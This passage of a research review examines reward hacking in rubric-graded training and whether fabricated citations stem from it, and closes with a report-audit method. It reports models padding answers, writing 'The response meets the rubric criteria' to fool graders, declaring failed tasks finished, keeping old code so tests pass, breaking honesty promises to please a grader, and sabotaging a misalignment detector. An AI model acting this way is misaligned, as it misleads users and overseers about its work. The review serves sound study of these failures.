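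The model trained with the weak medical grader also improved in some respects. Its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but these scores give about 20%. Both scores stayed above the original model's, so at least by rubric scores alone, this does not yet meet the threshold for reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*.

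A language model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied, or stated without the required explanation. In 29%, the grader accepted a related point, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim. A vague answer that touches on many subjects can benefit from all three mistakes. The strong grader made the same types of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but made only about a seventh as many.

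### A warning sign inside the model

Checking every answer with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. Software then calculates how probable those same words would be, according to the model, if the rubric were not there. The self-internalization gap is

Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

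The gap is normally negative, and as it approaches zero, the model writes more as if it could see the rubric. Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak graders, the gap stopped closing partway through training, around when the panel's score peaked, while the weak graders' own scores kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

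The panel scored the untrained model 0.75 when its prompt included the medical rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. The model could therefore already meet most of the criteria when it was given them. One way for a model to meet more of the criteria without being given them is to mention more things in its answer.

### Better grading and a worse answer

With the strong grader, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. But when the panel had the rubric, it preferred the trained medical model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

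The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, give an idea of what changed.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training against a rubric can lower quality through grading errors, which credit an answer for something it doesn't contain, and through gaps in the rubric, which leave some faults undetected even when the grader applies every criterion correctly. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Grading errors therefore seem to account for more than half of the fall in medicine and about four-fifths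 in science. Gaps in the rubric could explain most of the rest, although the strong grader still made some errors.

However, the instructions for the ratings without the rubric favoured the original model. The panel was to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The correctness rating also depended on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a model that wrote three times as much with the same proportion of errors would get a lower rating. These instructions are still reasonable for medical advice. The comparison also included no human readers.

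The result was also much weaker on HealthBench's questions. Excluding ties, the panel without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of those questions, compared with 82% of the study's own medical questions. The difference must come from the questions, although Mahmoud and colleagues consider it consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. They had trained the model on other rubrics, and this comparison used none. Training lengthened the model's answers less on HealthBench questions, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, which may be why the panel preferred the original model less often.

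### Why fuller answers score higher

A language model also sorted 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics by what the grader had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, close to the one in ten in the invented example.

With the strong grader, training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine. Specific factual statements, which carried about half the weight, improved by only 12.5 points. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training.

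Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53, comparing answers to the same question at different stages of training). They also contained more claims in total (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). Readers of the longer answers would find more errors mostly because there was more to read. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they trained each version only once.

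*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to establishing a cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and made answers four times as long. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in the text.

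Before any training, the researchers had edited 300 of the model's answers to see how different changes affected the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore raise its score by dropping the key advice and naming one more relevant item.

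They then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the grader combined them. When the grader gave credit only if several criteria were met together, appropriateness after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0. When it gave one score for the whole list, appropriateness was 36.7. Adding up separate points therefore caused part of the loss, but these changes recovered only a third to two-fifths of it. The rest may come from what the criteria leave out, or from points that models could still earn by adding material.

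Limiting length barely helped. A version whose answers were 42% shorter scored 27.1 for appropriateness, so the problem was mainly what the model wrote about. But rewards do encourage length when nothing limits it. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write instructions for everyday tasks, with an extra reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. In preliminary runs without that extra reward, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 149 tokens instead of 97 and scored 67.0 instead of 48.6. *How2Everything* calls this "verbosity hacking", though some of the added text may have been missing steps that readers needed.

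Answers can grow this way even with a good grader. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates a lot of grading error. In its runs on professional questions, answers grew towards the 5,000-token limit with every grader tested, and by the end 35–96% were cut off. The researchers say they can't tell from this whether the models were adding useful detail or exploiting the reward.

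The effect also varies by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing tasks. Two graders without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model about 90% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 1%. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any conclusion that depends on rubric-free graders, including the panel's.

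### Answers that vouch for themselves

Some models learned to add statements telling the grader that they had done the work. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a science question that required a derivation in statistical physics. One trained model earned full marks for an answer that described the derivation as complete, claimed to be "at least 7000 words long" and included the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." Another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

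Such claims became common as training went on, and by step 600 a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers. When the same grader marked the flagged answers again, with instructions to quote supporting text and ignore claims of compliance, the model's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404. The original marks had also become less useful for training. For 41.2% of questions, all eight answers had full marks, so the rubric score could no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

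The second model went through the same kind of rubric training with the same grader, but only 1.7% of its answers were flagged and its score barely changed on regrading. The models differed in their earlier training. The first had been trained to imitate complete answers by a larger model, which had been given the rubric and instructed to maximise its score. The second had been trained on the larger model's word-by-word predictions for the second model's own drafts. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers sometimes included claims of meeting the rubric, although it had been instructed not to mention it. The first model may have learned these phrases by imitation, and the reward then made them more frequent.

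In a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score, the problem persisted, and the model learned to write outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "discuss the performance implications" and scored 30 out of 30. By the end of that run, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

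These answers resemble the report from the research agent that declared all its references "cross-verified" when several of its links were broken. A grader that rewards an agent for describing work rather than doing it could teach the agent to make such a claim. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it doesn't establish that this is why that agent made the claim, since its developers may have trained it quite differently.

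### Planting a bias in the grader

Real graders have many preferences at once, which makes it difficult to trace a habit to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known preference themselves. Their reward is

biased score = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if a second grader detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of good wishes, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on medical questions.

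Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. In those runs, the biased score kept climbing while the ordinary score fell or levelled off. Since the training was otherwise the same, the planted bonus caused the reward hacking.

On medical questions, the model began exploiting the grader's preference for good wishes at about step 68, but its preference for self-praise only at about step 460. Early in training, good wishes were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was less common in good answers. Habits that already accompany good work seem to spread sooner because ordinary training reinforces them too. Headings and citations often accompany good work, so a model might also start exploiting a grader's preference for them early, although the study did not test those features.

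The planted biases harmed real ability to different degrees. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. Training with a bonus for particular words gave 44.4, and with a bonus for good wishes 43.2, both slightly above the untrained model. A developer who compared those two models only before and after training would have seen a small improvement and missed most of the harm from the bias.

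A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most accidental preferences. The model picked up the features in the same order when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, but they used only one small model, and the "ordinary" score also came from a model grader.

### Agents trained on whole reports

Developers have begun to use the same loop on agents that search and write full reports. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the rubric score is the largest part of the reward, with smaller terms for format, citations and searching. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric for each question and uses another to score reports against it. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has a language model write five to seven criteria per question under five permitted headings: coverage, depth, grounding in sources, fit with the instructions,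 and communication. No heading is specifically for avoiding false statements or unnecessary material, though criteria under grounding or communication could cover them.

*LongTraceRL* (2026) tested a related incentive on models that reason over long collections of text gathered by search agents. When answers could earn rubric credit even if their conclusion was wrong, average benchmark performance fell from 59.0 to 57.1. The paper attributes the drop to the model listing names from the text that looked like the ones the rubric rewarded. The drop is small, but the edits to medical answers had shown that the same habit could raise scores.

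The agent built by Shao and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on whole reports, and it is mixed. Rubric training raised the agent's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. But the version that earned the most reward during training, which had skipped the imitation stage, made many more tool calls and did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned what its particular grader, GPT-4.1-mini, scores highly. They also point out that when all the answers to a question are poor, a grader may choose between them on superficial features.

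Vague criteria made this mismatch more likely. In a shorter experiment, Shao and colleagues trained the agent with one general rubric for every question. Its score rose from 73.4 to 80.6 on a benchmark about scientific literature but fell on the other three. The small reward for searching could also encourage the appearance of thoroughness, since it counts up to three queries whether or not they find anything useful. The cap does remove any incentive to search endlessly.

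On the scientific benchmark, the finished agent's answers were less than a third as long as those from OpenAI's agent and had 36 citations on average, compared with 80 for OpenAI's. The finished agent beat the untrained model on 47 expert-written questions about genetic diseases, including on the share of cited claims that their sources fully supported. That comparison covers imitation and rubric training together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

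The four benchmarks can't show whether rubric training made the reports better or only fuller, because their graders also work from rubrics. Researchers would need to have readers check the claims in reports from before and after that training, without using the rubric. The medical results may overstate how much the same training would harm a research report, because a parent with a feverish baby needs one instruction near the top, whereas someone who asks for a literature review usually wants broad coverage.

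## Whether fabricated citations are reward hacking

Fabricated citations would be reward hacking if training favoured answers that looked sourced and models learned to supply references whether or not the sources existed. But models could also invent references for reasons unrelated to a reward for citing. When Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bonus for self-praise in a grader, a small model learned to praise itself. They did not test a bonus for citations, so their result does not show where invented references come from.

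### Four explanations and what they predict

The most familiar explanation is inability: the model can't recall or find the source, so it writes something that resembles one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why base models should make such errors even if their training text contained no mistakes. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them, and prove that

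error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when recognising − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is usually small after base training. There are few correct ways to cite a paper and a huge number of plausible wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is close to zero. A model can't work out the year or volume number from a paper's title, so it will also be bad at recognising the right citation. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. All three gave a plausible title, but none got the title or the year right.

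*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that every language model will make false statements on some inputs. This inability explains why a reference is wrong, but not why the model gave one instead of admitting that it had none.

Kalai and colleagues' answer to that is that guessing pays. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right expects p points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. If each wrong answer costs c points, it should guess only when

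p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, the model should guess only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined had no such penalty and gave no credit for "I don't know".

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers compare two OpenAI models on short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search can fail and a guess still scores better than no answer.

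This explanation fits birthdays better than references. A guessed birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, while a guess at a paper's title, authors and year will almost never be right. A grader that checked the reference would almost never reward such a guess, so the incentive to guess would be tiny. Models that learn to guess on short questions might still carry the habit over to references.

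A model might also invent references to comply with an instruction. If a user asks for five sources and the model can recall only three, it may make up the other two. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so it could increase this behaviour even if nobody rewarded citations.

The remaining explanation is that training rewarded answers for looking sourced. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Li and Aral found that invented links raise readers' trust as much as valid ones, which makes this explanation believable for citations. But it is hard to separate from obedience to an instruction to cite, because a grader that gives credit for following the instruction without checking the citations also rewards answers for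 looking sourced.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What should reduce invention |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | More invention for obscure sources than for famous ones | Better recall or search |
| Guessing pays | Invention wherever the model is unsure | Credit for "I don't know" |
| Obedience | More invention when a prompt asks for sources | Prompts that allow fewer sources or none |
| Reward for looking sourced | More invention after training with graders that don't check | Removing the reward or checking the sources |

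### The same models before and after post-training

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested these ideas on twelve models from three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The developers had released a copy from each stage of training, so each family had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after preference training, and a final release. None of the models had a search tool.

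There were 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions had a well-known source, 100 had a real but obscure source (cited by 2 to 49 other works), and 100 had no correct source. To make sure the last group was unanswerable, Naboulsi searched four databases and rejected any question that resembled an existing work.

Each model answered every question under four prompts. The first contained only the question, and the second added a request for at least two academic citations. The third included a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The fourth included a request for a thorough answer, about as long as the citation prompt would produce, but didn't mention sources. The fourth prompt matters because longer answers have more room for citations, real or fake.

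Software checked the citations against bibliographic and legal databases, and a model grader with web search examined any they did not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one invented citation. An answer with no citations counted as clean. Naboulsi registered the questions, predictions and statistical methods before running any model, and published a list of later changes.

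### What a request for citations does

The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Question and a request for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Only the prompt changed, so the request caused the 39.5-point rise in the post-trained models. The gap between how base and post-trained models responded was large in all three subjects, from 42.5 points in law to 48.9 in medicine.

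Length explains some of the rise. Asking for a thorough answer brought the post-trained models to 45.5%, about 11 points above the question alone. That increase is just over a quarter of the effect of asking for citations.

These figures depend heavily on a correction. Naboulsi checked 20 citations that the databases had accepted and found that 8 were fabricated, then had the grader re-examine 6,852 others that could have changed the result. Without the correction, asking for citations raised the rate from 31.7% to 57.2%, and asking for length had half as large an effect. The request for citations still matters more than length, but by a smaller margin than in the figures above.

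Counting the answers that contain at least one fabricated citation also exaggerates the change in the models' behaviour, because an answer with more citations has more chances to contain a fake one. Suppose the post-trained models had only doubled the number of citations in each answer, and each citation was as likely to be fake as before, independently of the others. The share of answers with a fabricated citation would have risen from 34.2% to 1 − (1 − 0.342)², or 56.7%. Doubling the citations could therefore account for more than half of the observed rise.

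Naboulsi's own adjustment also suggests that much of the harm comes from citing more. The request multiplied the odds of fabrication about 102 times as much in post-trained models as in base models, but only about 9.5 times as much when Naboulsi held the number of citations constant. This doesn't cleanly divide the effect into two parts, because the request itself increases the number of citations.

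The base models mostly gave no citations when the prompt asked for them, so their low rates don't show that they were careful. A base model continues text rather than following instructions. OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release.

Naboulsi later added three models, for a total of fifteen. The result for post-trained models barely changed: the request raised fabrication from 35.2% to 74.9%. But the rate also rose in one of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, from 47.8% to 71.7%, while it fell in the other three base models. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Perhaps Qwen's base training included a lot of question-and-answer text, which would have taught it to respond to requests by imitation. If a model can show this pattern before any post-training, rewards aren't necessary to produce it.

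Models may cite more when asked for citations because they follow instructions. Naboulsi acknowledges that this explains the effect at least as well as a reward for citing does. The models also cited less when told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, which gives this explanation some support. Across all twelve models, 31.9% of answers to that prompt had a citation, compared with 67.7% for the question alone. The drop also fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation, because the prompt made leaving a blank better than guessing badly.

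The exact rates are uncertain. Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand. The grader found 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. No second person checked the labels. The grader also became harsher partway through the study, though Naboulsi found no sign that this affected the comparison between stages of training.

### When the rise happens

If rewards caused the fabrication, most of it should appear when developers start training with preferences or rewards. It mostly appears earlier.

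| Stage | Odds of a fabricated citation (base = 1) | Citations per answer: Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.0 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Preference training | 17.1 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Final release | 17.0 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.31 |

Supervised fine-tuning involves no rewards, but it multiplied the odds of a fabricated citation by ten, about four-fifths of the total rise on a logarithmic scale. The example answers presumably taught the models to answer questions and to include references when an answer would normally have them, but could not teach them every reference they would need. So most of the increase can be explained by the models imitating these answers without knowing the right references.

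Preference training multiplied the odds by another 1.7 and raised the number of citations per answer by 53–75%, depending on the family. We would expect this if the preferences favoured answers with more citations, as users' votes on Search Arena did. But the preferences could also have favoured longer or more complete answers, with citations increasing as a side effect. The final training stage changed almost nothing. For the two Tülu families, this stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which may never have rewarded a citation.

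Rewards could also have acted indirectly. Developers often use a stronger model to write the example answers for fine-tuning. If rewards had trained that stronger model to cite too readily, a new model could learn to do the same by imitating it. Wang, Shi and colleagues saw something similar when a model imitated another's claims to have met the rubric. Naboulsi's comparison can't rule out this indirect effect, because it doesn't trace where the examples came from.

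### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions with obscure sources. The model can't easily produce a source for these questions or for unanswerable ones, so inability should affect both about equally. A larger rise on questions with obscure sources would therefore point to incentives.

On the obscure questions, the rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size with twelve models, and an 83% chance with fifteen. With fifteen, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Rates on unanswerable questions rose more slowly, perhaps because they started higher and had less room to rise.

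This counts against the idea that models invent sources selectively, where the temptation is greatest. It is weaker evidence about rewards in general. A grader that never checks citations would reward an invented source just as much on a question about a famous paper, so a reward for looking sourced could easily produce a similar rise across questions. Naboulsi's prediction was reasonable, but the reward explanation doesn't depend on it.

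### Signals inside the model

Naboulsi also looked for signs of fabrication inside the smaller Tülu model with a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Naboulsi measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen fabricated citation above a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

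A probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones scored 0.947 on new statements of the same type but only 0.434 on citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from other questions. The model's internal activity therefore differs between real and invented citations, but not in the way it differs between true and false statements in general.

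This doesn't show that the model knows a citation is fake. The probe could be picking up how familiar a title is, or the subject of the question, since some subjects may have more fabricated citations than others. Naboulsi checked that question difficulty didn't explain the result, but the measure had only five levels. If the signal is real, the model had information that could have helped it hold back a fake reference. Either poor training or a reward for citing could explain why it didn't.

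### A grader that can't check

Naboulsi tested whether a careless grader would favour fabrication by building a preference model that used only four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and the journals or other venues looked. Naboulsi trained it on answers from the Tülu models and tested it on pairs of OLMo 2 answers, one from the base model and one from the final release. It scored the final release's answer higher in 86% of the pairs.

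This result doesn't show what the graders that developers actually use would prefer. Half of the training answers came from post-trained models, and the preference model seems to have learned to favour those. If so, the test mainly shows that post-training makes answers more citation-heavy in both families, which the counts had already established.

When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference for the final release fell to 51.6%. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewarded quantity and was hardly influenced by how scholarly the citations looked. The evidence for the second claim is thin. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, most likely because neither answer had any citations. In the other 48 pairs, the preference model chose the final release 38 times, which is unlikely to be chance. How scholarly the citations look may therefore matter when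 both answers have some.

Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". That seems right, though perhaps slightly generous to the reward explanation, given how much of the rise comes before any reward. The findings don't carry over directly to research agents, because the models studied were fairly small and worked from memory. An agent with a search tool can find a real source, and its developers may have rewarded it specifically for citing. The study also provides no evidence about real sources that don't support the claim, because the grader never used that category.

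### Work that looks finished

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a broader argument in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, drawing on his use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult software and research tasks. He wrote that the models often skipped parts of the work, exaggerated what they had done, and reported that they had finished. They tended to skip the parts that were hardest to get right and where a gap would be least obvious. Their reports often listed many completed steps, sometimes with tick marks, but revealed little about the quality of the work.

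Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. He suspects the models have a collection of habits that scored well in training, mainly because graders could not properly assess hard-to-check tasks. He doesn't think they have a coherent plan to deceive. This is essentially the reward explanation applied to everything a model does, not just citations.

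Greenblatt's best evidence is that the models often seemed able to identify the problem when he asked. One model ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the task was done, although the script had failed with error messages. When Greenblatt found that the computers didn't work, it turned out that the model had seen the failure. In another case, he asked a model to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described this as keeping the old versions "for backward compatibility". When he asked whether it had actually made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

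A reader of the Redwood Research blog asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. Greenblatt's examples partly answer this, since a model that gives the correct assessment when asked must have been able to make one. But a pointed question can also hint at the answer, and Greenblatt noticed that a model sometimes took a request to look for problems as a sign that there was one, even when there wasn't. A better check would be to ask the same question about tasks the model had completed properly and see whether it still reported problems.

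Some of this behaviour has other possible explanations. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before reaching its context limit, the most text it can work with at once, and Greenblatt attributes much of Opus 4.6's improvement to its larger limit. A model that stops for this reason may simply have learned to avoid being cut off, but that doesn't explain why it would describe the work as finished.

Greenblatt acknowledges that his evidence comes mostly from his own work, which is unusually difficult and autonomous, and that he often can't tell whether a model is misaligned or lacks skill. He gave a roughly 70% chance that the specific problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist in work that even experts struggle to judge. Much scientific research is of that kind. However, none of his examples involves citations, and he didn't compare models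 trained with different rewards.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Researchers had already found that training on human ratings can make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, compared how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after such training. In programming, the trained models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed all the evaluators' tests. Their programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. Nobody designed the training to produce misleading answers, so it is a closer parallel to research assistants than experiments that deliberately plant a faulty reward.

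Such a model needn't have any concept of a grader. It may just have acquired habits that graders happened to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards, a more specific tendency that they call reward-seeking.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded a certain behaviour and developers who wanted the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

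gap = R(grader wants it, developers don't) − R(developers want it, grader doesn't),

where R is how often the model shows the behaviour. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers set the two preferences against each other because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too, and do it for their sake.

They checked the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each version had learned to please.

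They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The model also became more likely to follow the grader's preferences on harmless matters of coding style in a set of programming tasks.

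This experiment is better evidence about rewards than Greenblatt's examples, because it compares the same model at different stages and changes only its beliefs. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, and that the model may then act against its developers' wishes. But released versions of o3 had safety training, and the experiment didn't involve citations.

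The method could be adapted to fabricated citations. Researchers could teach one copy of a research agent that its grader counts citations while users want only checked ones, and teach the other copy the reverse. If the first copy invented more references than the second, that would suggest the agent cites partly to satisfy its grader. If the copies behaved the same, reward hacking would still be possible, since a habit learned from rewards can persist without any belief about a grader.

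### Whether it spreads beyond research

Fabricated citations would matter more if the same training also made models less trustworthy at other tasks, and there is some evidence that reward hacking can spread in this way. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open OpenAI model that others had trained to cheat on tests. It responded much more to the grader's supposed preferences than the original did, with an average gap of 86 points instead of 33. Training on one kind of cheating had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general, at least in programming.

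An Anthropic study found a more serious effect, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. After a model had learned to hack its rewards, researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming.

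A habit can spread from one task to others, and later training can remove it from some but not the rest. This makes it risky to judge a research assistant by how it behaves in ordinary chat. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting but not another, which would fit an assistant that is honest in conversation but careless with references in long reports.

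None of this shows that inventing citations leads to sabotage. The models that behaved worst had learned to cheat deliberately or had received intense training on programming tasks. A model that makes up a reference because a user asked for five may have no broader problem. If fabrication comes mostly from imitation and obedience, as Naboulsi's results by stage suggest, there is less reason to expect it to lead to other misbehavior.

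### An experiment that would settle the cause

To find out whether rewards cause fabricated citations, researchers could start with one fine-tuned model and train three copies, with the same questions, the same amount of training and the same limit on length. The copies would differ only in how the reward treats citations:

- **No reward.** The grader sees each answer with its citations removed.
- **Unchecked reward.** The answer earns a bonus for including citations, whether or not they exist.
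- **Checked reward.** The answer earns the same bonus only if software confirms that the sources exist.

If rewarding a model for looking well sourced causes it to fabricate citations, the copy with the unchecked reward should invent more references than the other two. The researchers would need to measure the share of citations that are fake as well as the share of answers that contain a fake one. Otherwise, a model that only cited more would seem to have become less honest.

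If inability is the main cause, a similar share of citations should be fake in all three copies, and the share should fall when the models can search. If obedience is the main cause, a request for sources should raise fabrication even in the copy that wasn't rewarded for citing. To test whether the models fabricate because guessing scores better than saying "I don't know", the researchers could repeat all three runs with some credit for "I don't know" on questions the model can't answer. They should also repeat each run several times, because training runs can differ by chance.

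More than one explanation could be right. A model might learn to include references by imitation, invent them because it can't recall real ones, and do so more often because a grader gives credit for them. The experiment would show how much each contributes. The researchers could also test the trained models on unrelated tasks to see whether the unchecked reward had made them more likely to exaggerate their work.

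Even a clear result would show only that such a reward can cause fabrication, not that it did so in a particular commercial assistant. To find out whether it did, the developer would have to retrain the assistant with a different reward for citations.

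## Detecting reports that look more thorough than they are

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial assistant to learn why its reports fail, but they can audit the reports. An audit has six steps:

1. Split the report into single claims.
2. Mark the claims that need a source.
3. Check that each cited source exists.
4. Check that the source supports the claim.
5. Compare the cited pages with those the trace shows the agent opened.
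6. Look for missing opposing evidence and repeated content.

### Counting the claims

Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because a sentence can be half right. In the one about PwC's investment in AI, the press release supported only one of the two figures. Splitting also isolates statements about the agent's own work, such as "all references have been cross-verified". Outside sources can't verify these, so the auditor should set them aside to compare with the trace. Software often skips text that is awkward to split. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, for example, leaves out tables, where a report on drug prices would put most of its figures.

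Marking the claims that need a source catches unsourced claims, which checking only the citations would miss. This marking requires judgement, since two auditors may disagree about what counts as common knowledge.

Suppose that ten claims in a report need a source. Eight of them cite one, and in five cases the source supports the claim. Then

- coverage = 8/10 = 80%
- accuracy among cited claims = 5/8 = 62.5%
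- overall support = 5/10 = 50%.

Overall support is coverage multiplied by accuracy. If the agent deleted its three bad citations and kept the claims, accuracy would rise to 100%, but overall support would still be 50%. If it attached irrelevant sources to the two uncited claims, coverage would rise to 100%, but overall support would stay at 50%. Overall support is therefore the hardest of these figures to raise by changing only how the report looks, although an agent could still raise it by making only claims that are easy to support.

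### Checking that sources exist

Software can request every link in a report and look up the dead ones in an archive. References given by author and title are harder to check. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models check such references. It gave each model a mix of real computer-science references, invented ones and ones with altered details, and asked which were bad.

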